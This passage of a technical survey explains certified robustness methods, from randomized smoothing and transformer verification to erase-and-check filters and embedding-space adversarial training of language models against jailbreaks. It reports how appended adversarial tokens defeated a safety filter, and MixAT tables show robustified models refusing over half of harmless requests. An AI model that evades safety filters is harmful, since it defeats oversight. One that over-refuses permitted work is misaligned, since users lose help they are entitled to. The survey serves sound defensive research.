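Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure runs f on n copies and returns the most common class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. Otherwise, it abstains. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

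An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent without leaving the certified ball. In the example above, a change of length 1.0 can reduce A's share of the vote from 99% to 63%. The smoothed classifier still predicts A, as the certificate guarantees. But with 100 copies and two classes, the test requires at least 67 votes, so the procedure would abstain about four times in five. With 1,000 copies, it would almost always return a prediction.

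### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The proof depends only on the share of noisy copies that f assigns to A. It therefore works for a network with any architecture and any number of parameters. A larger network does not loosen the guarantee, whereas interval bounds widen with every layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that smoothing changes only what happens before the network's input layer and after its output layer. Size matters only because a larger network takes longer to process each noisy copy.

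The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so it is lost if someone deploys the base network f alone to save time. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, while the certified radius is at most 0.95. The noisy copies therefore practically never fall inside the certified ball, and the votes give almost no direct evidence about how f behaves there. g can have a valid certificate at x even if f misclassifies x or has adversarial examples very close to it.

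The certificate is also probabilistic. In a test of 500 images with α = 0.001, the expected number of images given too large a radius is at most 0.5. Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unsuitable for security-critical uses, and add that lowering it would require many more noisy copies. But the certificate seems to weaken only slightly without more copies. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to 1.15, and the ceiling from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depends little on α. The chance of error never reaches zero, but the errors come from fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

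### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

An ordinary network does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with noise of the same σ. With a ResNet-50, they certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

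Salman and colleagues raised these figures with adversarial training. Training f against PGD in the usual way isn't enough, because the certificate depends on how f votes on noisy images. They therefore attack g. The vote itself is a count and gives no useful gradient, so they average the probabilities that f gives to the correct class over several noisy copies, and search for the altered image that makes this average lowest. One training step works as follows:

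1. Draw between one and eight noise samples for each image.
2. Run PGD or a similar attack on the image. At each step, add every noise sample, average the probabilities of the correct class, and move against this average. The noise stays the same throughout.
3. Add the same noise samples to the altered image and train f on the results.

Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average cross-entropy of the noisy copies, but this can favour an altered image that g classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Suppose that at one altered image f gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 60% of the copies and 0.001 on the rest. The average cross-entropy is 2.8, but the correct class wins the vote. At another altered image f gives the correct class 0.4 on every copy and a single wrong class 0.6. The average cross-entropy is 0.9, but every vote is wrong. Averaging the probabilities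 before taking the cross-entropy gives the correct class 0.59 at the first image and 0.40 at the second, so the attack picks the second, which g misclassifies.

This search is approximate. As in certified training, the approximation can't make a certificate false, but a poor search can leave f's votes less consistent, which lowers p and shrinks the certified radii.

On ImageNet, with the same architecture and certification procedure, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2, and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger:

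| ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Noise training only | Attacks on the smoothed classifier | With pre-training and extra unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

Each figure comes from the best of many networks at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole column.

### Denoising with diffusion models

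In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues obtained strong certificates without training a network for the purpose. They put a diffusion model, which is trained to remove Gaussian noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Together the two models form the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged.

The smoothing noise has to match the noise used to train the diffusion model, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes how to do this. At timestep t, the diffusion model is trained on images scaled by √αₜ with added noise of variance 1 − αₜ. Smoothing with σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ and then multiplying the noisy image by √αₜ gives an image in this form. For αₜ = 0.8, σ is 0.5. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and the classifier's prediction for that estimate counts as one vote.

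Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report ImageNet results for this method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. They also test two ways of choosing σ separately for each image. The figures are certified accuracies with 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, and include results from the final version of their paper.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
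|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | 0.25 | 80.4% | 70.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zeros occur because 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ. At radius 1, the 52.4% compares with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, whose certificates are deterministic. At radius 2, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 28%, slightly higher than that of diffusion denoising, which used over thirty times as many parameters. Tests on ImageNet usually cover only a few hundred images, so a difference of four points could be due to chance.

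Choosing σ per image is valid only if an attacker can't change the choice. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate holds as long as σ stays constant within the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each classifier gets half of the allowed error. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries the noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that certifies the image.

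Sun and colleagues emphasise that their method works across all radii, and its advantage is that it does so with one classifier. On ImageNet, however, plain denoising beats it at every radius up to 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and at radius 2 with σ = 1.

Other recent work improves the denoising. A denoised image differs slightly from a real photograph, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certificates from training the classifier to handle this difference. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) removes the noise over many steps instead of one. On ImageNet, a variant does better than single-step denoising at σ = 1.5 and 2, where a single step must estimate most of the image's detail at once.

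### The cost per prediction

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on one GPU. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about two months, which helps explain why, as Hu and colleagues note, most evaluations use at most 1,000 images. A prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Denoising adds computation for every copy. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 10,000 copies with a fixed σ, and 23 seconds with their own method. The copies are independent, so using more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

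Many of these copies are unnecessary. If 990 of the first 1,000 agree and the user only needs a radius of σ, the answer is already clear. But one can't recompute the ordinary confidence limit after every copy and stop once it is high enough, because each check adds another chance of error. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, use a sequential test that stays valid no matter when sampling stops.

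A simple version of such a test works like a series of bets. To certify a radius of σ, we must rule out that p is at most Φ(1), or 0.841. We start with a stake of 1 and guess that p is 0.99. We multiply the stake by 0.99/0.841 for every copy that gets class A, and by 0.01/0.159 for every copy that doesn't. If p were 0.841 or less, the stake would not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1,000 would be at most 0.1%. We can certify the image as soon as the stake reaches 1,000, which takes about 50 copies if p is 0.99.

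The guess affects only the speed. With a guess of 0.85, the same image would need about 700 copies, but the chance of a false certificate would still be at most 0.1%. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein train a small model to supply a good starting guess for each image, and report that their method achieves similar certification performance with a twentieth of the usual number of samples.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a quick test, or proxy, that uses one noisy copy of the image. For instance, the proxy could accept the prediction if the highest class score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of ordinary images so that, over future images, an attacker can get the proxy to accept a changed prediction at most 5% of the time.

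The smoothing theorem extends this limit from ordinary images to attacked ones. By the argument above, a change of length r can raise the probability of an error from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an error rate of 2.7% before the attack guarantees a rate of at most 5% after it. At r = 0.5, the same guarantee would require an error rate of at most 0.4% before the attack, which explains why the method works best at small radii.

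On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1% of predictions. The proxy accepted 56.1%, and it needs only one copy, plus 50 to decide the prediction. Running the full certificate only on images that the proxy rejected raised the share accepted or certified to 72.4%, using an average of 829 copies.

The 5% is an average over images, and attackers can often choose their image. An attacker who finds an image on which the proxy fails can reuse it. The 0.1% chance of error in Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to each image separately.

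Two other papers from 2026 avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate network to estimate the radius in one pass. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A learned estimate or a linear approximation gives a lower bound on p only with a bound on its error. The 52-point gain is therefore a reason to check what the 81.0% figure guarantees before comparing it with sampled certificates.

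### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink with dimension

Cohen and colleagues proved that, given only the class probabilities, the changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball. The conversion to ℓ∞, which divides the radius by √d for an image with d values, therefore can't be improved without knowing more about f. This conversion puts smoothing at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10. Diffusion denoising certifies 7.3% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, whereas IBP training certifies about 35% at 8/255. The gap is much smaller at lower radii. Denoising certifies 57.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers 2.3/255, and the best certified training reaches 64.5% at 2/255.

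On full-size ImageNet, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. Certifying against a change of one 8-bit step in every pixel value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. The table above shows a certified accuracy of 34.8% at a radius of 1.5.

Higher resolution partly compensates by letting a classifier tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier that needs only the coarse picture can tolerate four times the σ. Since √d is also four times larger, the implied ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. The results partly fit this. At σ = 1, diffusion denoising gives 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but only 48.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and much smaller images. However, many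 ImageNet classes differ in fine detail, which averaging destroys.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. For ℓ∞, noise drawn independently for each value seems unlikely to help. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, each of the d values gives weak evidence of the shift, and a worst-case f could combine all of it into evidence whose strength grows with √d. Among independent noises of equal variance, Gaussian noise makes small shifts hardest to detect, so in high dimensions another independent noise would need at least as large a variance for the same ℓ∞ radius.

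## Transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, and so are many recent image classifiers. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Attention layers then combine information from different positions in the sequence.

The methods described so far are harder to apply to transformer language models for two reasons. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes its output hard to bound. Text also changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can replace or add words but can't make the arbitrarily small changes possible with pixels.

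### Attention and Lipschitz bounds

For each position in the sequence, attention scores every position by multiplying each of the two positions' vectors by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the results. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the vectors, with further learned matrices applied.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. A simple example has three one-dimensional inputs, x, t and −t, and all learned weights set to 1. At x = 0, every score for the first position is zero, so each input gets an attention weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts attention weight from −t to t, and the output rises at a rate of 2t²/3 + 1/3. This slope is 1 for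 t = 1, about 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

A language model's inputs are bounded because its vocabulary is finite. For bounded inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is at most of order √n for n tokens, and that this bound is tight for reasonable lengths. But multiplying such bounds over many layers gives a bound too large to be useful. For 1,000 tokens, √n is about 32, and the product over 32 layers is about 10⁴⁸, ignoring constant factors.

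Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention whose Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs. It replaces the dot product of the query and key vectors with their negative squared distance, and computes both vectors with the same learned matrix. The bound on its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant still grows like √n log n, where n is the sequence length. They used it to build an invertible network for modelling text rather than a certified classifier.

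### Linear bounds through attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), presents the first verifier for these networks. It passes linear bounds through the layers, much as CROWN does for ReLU networks, and adds bounds for products. If x is at least ℓx and y is at least ℓy, then (x − ℓx)(y − ℓy) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ ℓy·x + ℓx·y − ℓx·ℓy.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. The error is (x − ℓx)(y − ℓy), so it can be as large as the product of the two intervals' widths. If earlier layers make both intervals twice as wide, this error can become four times as large, whereas the gap between a ReLU and its linear upper bound only doubles.

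The softmax loosens the bounds further. With two scores a and b, the first weight is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, this weight is at most 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives an upper bound of 2.72/0.74, or about 3.7, because it ignores that eᵃ appears in both. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for the whole function and uses them to verify more MNIST images on small attention networks.

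Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so a full backward pass needs coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by passing bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On a small model, this took 24 seconds instead of 141 and gave almost the same bounds.

The tested transformers classified reviews as positive or negative. They had up to three layers and vectors of length 256, or about 1.6 million parameters excluding the embeddings. The threat model allowed the embedding of one word to move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The table shows average radii for ten reviews from the Yelp dataset. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction.

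| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

As the network grows from one layer to three, the certified radius falls from about half of the distance in the last column to 7% of it. Shi and colleagues considered BERT, then a widely used language model, too difficult to verify tightly.

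This kind of certificate covers a word substitution only if the new word's embedding lies within the radius. For a single changed word, trying every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary gives an exact answer in 30,000 model calls. Two changed words would take 900 million calls, so bounds are mainly useful for several changes at once. But the three-layer model's average certified radius at two positions was only 0.035.

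Later work has improved precision more than scale. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) works towards computing the smallest adversarial change exactly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still considers only encoders, which are used to classify text rather than generate it. The two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition are far smaller than Shi and colleagues' three-layer models.

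### Smoothing with masks and synonyms

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so attention poses no difficulty. For text, it uses random masking instead of Gaussian noise, which doesn't apply to tokens. To classify a text of n words, the method keeps k of them at random, masks the others, and runs the classifier. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker replaces d of the n words. A masked copy is unaffected if it keeps none of the replaced words, which has probability C(n − d, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The share of votes for any class can therefore fall by at most

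Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

Let p be the winning class's share of the votes and Δ the chance that a copy keeps at least one replaced word. If p − Δ is above ½, the prediction can't change. When each copy keeps four of a text's 20 words, Δ is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three, so a share of 0.9 certifies the prediction against any two replacements. Proving that the share is at least 0.9, with a 0.1% chance of error, takes about 930 votes out of 1,000, so each text requires about 1,000 model calls.

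A similar certificate replaces each word at random with one from its list of synonyms, and the attacker may substitute only listed synonyms. If every list has ten words, and the lists of a word and its replacement share eight, changing two words leaves an overlap of 0.8² = 0.64 between the distributions of random copies of the original and altered texts. The vote share can then fall by at most 0.36, so a share of 0.9 again certifies two changes, but not three.

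Both certificates prove that a classifier's label stays the same, and they work best when the attacker can change only a few words. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that people trying to get harmful answers from a language model don't need to keep their changes small and may add more text than the original request contains. If the attacker controls half of the words, Δ is at least ½ no matter how many words each copy keeps, so masking can't certify anything.

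### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues propose a different certificate for this case, using a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

In the simplest threat model, the attacker may add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure erases up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on the prompt after each step. One of these shortened prompts must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure rejects every version with up to d added tokens.

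The same argument works if the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere or scatter tokens throughout the request, but the procedure then has to check many more versions. The table gives the number of filter calls for a ten-token request when the attacker adds as many tokens as allowed and the filter rejects none of the versions.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 5 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
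|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 66 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,944 | about 1.05 billion |

For example, if five tokens are added to the end of a 10-token prompt, the filter checks the resulting prompt at lengths of 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 tokens.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model prompted to judge requests, recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test set. Without the erasing step, an automated attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

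Certified accuracy doesn't fall as d grows, but the additional checks give the filter more chances to reject a safe prompt by mistake. A filter that labels every prompt harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT did about as well against inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens, taking 0.3 seconds per prompt. It took 4.6 seconds against up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds against up to six.

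The guarantee covers only added tokens, so the filter may not recognise a harmful request that an attacker has reworded or translated. The 120 test requests came from the same collection as the training examples, so 100% probably overstates how well the filter recognises other harmful requests. The certificate applies to the filter's verdict, not to what the language model writes in reply to a prompt that the filter accepts.

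### Newer certificates for language models

Several papers since late 2025 claim certificates for large language models, and two of them extend smoothing. *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with denoising and clustering, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses a form of random masking intended for systems whose instructions and chat template must stay fixed. If such a certificate depends on the share of masked copies that agree, the counting argument above still limits it, which makes long additions by an attacker difficult to cover.

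*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on variations of a prompt, allowing up to 10% of them to fail. This guarantee is useful for ordinary changes, such as typing errors, but gives little protection from an attacker, who can search for the variations that fail.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers changes to the training data instead of the prompt. It builds on a method that splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two. If 60 of 100 models choose one token and 35 choose another, changing any 12 training examples can't alter the result. Generating each token requires a call to every model.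 In generated text, each token affects all the later ones, and many different wordings are acceptable. The paper therefore certifies that an attacker can't cause particular harmful outputs, which is a weaker property than keeping the text identical.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) claims a certificate for whole conversations, composed from smaller bounds. Such a certificate can't be stronger than the bounds and assumptions it starts from. For example, if we know only that each turn fails with probability at most 1%, the bound for ten turns is about 10%, and the 1% limit must hold regardless of what happened in earlier turns.

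The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that certifying text generation and instruction-following end to end is still challenging. It finds that certificates most naturally apply to individual components, such as the image encoder.

### Adversarial training in embedding space

Adversarial training has scaled to much larger language models than certification has. The direct approach is to search for harmful token sequences at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. R2D2, an early method of this kind, needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues reduced this to 20 by perturbing embeddings instead of tokens (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024).

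Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal and a harmful reply. The inner search adds a vector δ of length at most ε to each token's embedding, where ε is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. It takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply as probable as possible. The weight update then lowers

log f(harmful reply | x + δ) − log f(refusal | x + δ) − log f(normal reply | ordinary prompt),

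where f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The third term is there because a model trained only on the first two could learn to refuse everything. This method is called CAT. A variant called CAPO drops the third term and instead penalises departures from the original model's probabilities.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to attacks that use real text, and one CAPO model resisted every attack in the main evaluation. But they tested only 40 harmful requests, so a true failure rate of 7% could still have produced no failures. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under a token attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would give with only four models.

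*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), also perturbs the model's internal values. The inner search changes the vectors at the prompt's positions in four layers, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each. The most successful of six attacks on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters worked 49% of the time on the original model and 7% after training with perturbed embeddings and internal values. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways around the defence by hand.

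*MixAT* (2025) starts the embedding search from reworded versions of the harmful request, because embedding perturbations alone don't cover rewording well. It also counts a request as a failure if any of seven tests gets a harmful answer, which is much stricter than averaging over attacks. The table shows its results for 40 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones designed to reveal excessive refusal.

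| Model | Harmful request answered: original | CAT | MixAT | Harmless request answered: original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

MixAT is far more robust than CAT in these tests, and training the 32-billion-parameter model took only about five hours on two GPUs. But three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests. They answered 85% to 97.5% of a set of 40 simpler harmless questions.

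Refusals can also depend on style. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Its responses to harmful requests depended on phrasing in the same way, so the training had partly taught it to recognise a style of request.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduced WARDEN, the most recent of these methods. WARDEN keeps the same inner search but gives more weight to the training examples with the highest loss. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ adapts during training. With τ = 1, an example with loss 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with loss 0. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, this weighting reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44% to 21%. No attacks succeeded against one Llama 3 model, but it answered only 65%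 of simple harmless questions.

Like Sinha and colleagues' method for images, WARDEN minimises the worst-case loss over distributions near the training data. But WARDEN's distributions only reweight the existing training examples, so the worst case doesn't cover new prompts that an attacker might write.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have succeeded almost every time on widely used models, so success rates under standard attacks should count as lower bounds.

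### Why embedding robustness doesn't certify text

Even if the gradient search in these methods found the true worst case, the result wouldn't certify a model against changes to the text. As *MixAT* notes, a perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token. Real tokens may also lie far outside the ball. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used. The ball also excludes prompts with added tokens, because it contains only sequences with the same number of positions as the original prompt.

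Robustness to perturbed embeddings seems to help against attacks in real text, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation. Its bound applies to linear transformers in a simplified model of learning from examples in the prompt, so it doesn't certify the networks in the table.

The loss is also defined on particular replies. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a proof can rule out every wrong one. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10²²⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens. A proof that one harmful reply is improbable gives almost no guarantee about the others, many of which could have the same meaning. A certificate about meaning would need a formal test of which replies are harmful. In practice that test is another trained classifier, so the certificate would apply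 to that classifier's labels, including the wrong ones.

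## What a certified accuracy does and does not guarantee

A certificate applies to a network's prediction on one input, for one norm and one radius, with the network's weights fixed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have such a certificate and a correct prediction. People also call test results and whole systems "certified", but the proofs directly support only claims about single predictions.

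### From test images to new ones

A certificate for a test image almost never applies to a new photograph. The certified ball contains slightly altered copies of the test image, and another photograph, even of the same object, almost always lies far outside it. Certifying the new photograph requires running the verifier again.

If the n test images are a random sample from a population, the certified accuracy p measured on them estimates the certified accuracy on that population, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The largest LipNeXt model certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and on 50,000 images the margin is about 0.4 points. For a smoothing result of 50% on 500 images, it is about 4.4 points. The formula also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network's settings.

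Neither margin covers inputs from another population. The same LipNeXt might certify 60% of the pictures from a security camera, or 5%, and testing it on more ImageNet photographs wouldn't narrow that range. Each certificate would still be valid, because the proofs don't depend on where an input comes from, but the number of inputs that get a certificate could change, and so could the number of certified predictions that are right. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on the standard image collections transfer well, since those collections are not very diverse. They add that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because all the other images in a dataset might lie within that distance of a given image, or none might.

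The margins also apply only to images chosen at random. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will choose one without a certificate, and LipNeXt fails to certify 58.8% of them.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, although papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the network misclassifies the input, the certificate guarantees that it will predict the same wrong class everywhere within that radius.

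If a classifier returns the same class for every input, with a constant vote share of 0.75, smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, 90% of those certificates would be for wrong predictions.

An input that an attacker has already altered can still receive a certificate. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a classifier returns "cat" above zero and "dog" below. An attacker takes a cat at 0.3 and moves it by 1, to −0.7. A verifier that receives only the altered input will correctly certify "dog" with a radius of 0.7. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

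If an attacker can change an image by at most ε, a certificate with a radius larger than ε on the image we receive proves that any attack left the prediction unchanged. Wong and Kolter's proposal to flag uncertified images relies on this argument. The argument doesn't apply if, for example, the certified radius is 0.7 and the attacker moved an image of a cat by more than that. The certificate also can't show whether the prediction for the original image was right.

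An altered input can also be certified for the wrong class. If the original has a certified radius of R for "cat" and the altered input has a certified radius of r for "dog", the balls of those radii around the two inputs can't overlap, so the attacker must have moved the input by at least R + r.

Certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so the objection about wrong predictions doesn't apply to it. The constant classifier has a certified accuracy of only 10% up to a radius of 0.34, and zero beyond it. For the images that are counted, no attack within the radius can make the prediction wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that certified accuracy requires knowing the true labels, which researchers have for a test set but a deployed system doesn't.

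Certified accuracy does not measure how often certified predictions are right, which a user who sees a certificate next to a prediction would want to know. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0%, so it misclassifies 43.0% of images. If a quarter of those wrong predictions also had certificates (a made-up share), a certified prediction would be right about 79% of the time. If none did, every certified prediction would be right.

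### Whether certificates help an attacker

Cullen and colleagues also argue, citing their own earlier work, that certificates may make a system less secure. An attacker who sees a radius of r knows that searching within that distance is pointless and can start further out. For a linear classifier, where an exact vote share gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, the attacker can use the radius and the direction of the gradient to find an adversarial example in one step.

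How much publishing certificates helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. Most of this literature assumes an attacker who knows the weights, and such an attacker can compute the certificates anyway. An attacker who can only submit images and see the predicted class does gain from seeing the radius. But a smoothing service that publishes its vote shares reveals the same information, since the radius is calculated from them.

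An attacker cannot succeed within the certified radius of a correctly classified image, even if the radius is published. Publishing it may shorten the search for adversarial examples, but it doesn't create them or bring them closer. A network without certificates may be harder to search but still much easier to fool, if its adversarial examples are nearer. Cullen and colleagues advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which has little downside and seems sensible for a service that keeps its weights secret.

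More broadly, they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections, which they call security theatre. Misunderstanding what the threat model includes would be enough to cause this. For example, an attacker who uses a different norm from the certificate's may find adversarial examples that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers round after nearly every operation, in both the verifier and the network, so a valid proof can apply to a slightly different function from the one in use.

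Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack on a complete verifier. They trained small convolutional networks with PGD and then, for each image:

1. Dimmed the image until the verifier only just certified it. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth made the verifier refuse.
2. Used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the margin closest to zero.
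3. Added random noise of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of the altered image and kept whatever lowered the margin in the real program, until rounding error tipped the prediction.

"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" tests whether rounding errors allow adversarial examples that a verifier has ruled out. It uses 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five standard programs for computing the same convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. The attack found such an example in 82 of the 320 cases. The most vulnerable program, which used a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases. The adversarial examples differed between programs even though the network weights were the same.

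These false certificates all concern images that Jia and Rinard had dimmed until the worst-case margin was close to zero. Few ordinary photographs should have a margin that small, so rounding probably changes a published certified accuracy by much less than sampling error does. Rounding matters more when an attacker can submit any image, because the attacker can search for one with a margin near zero.

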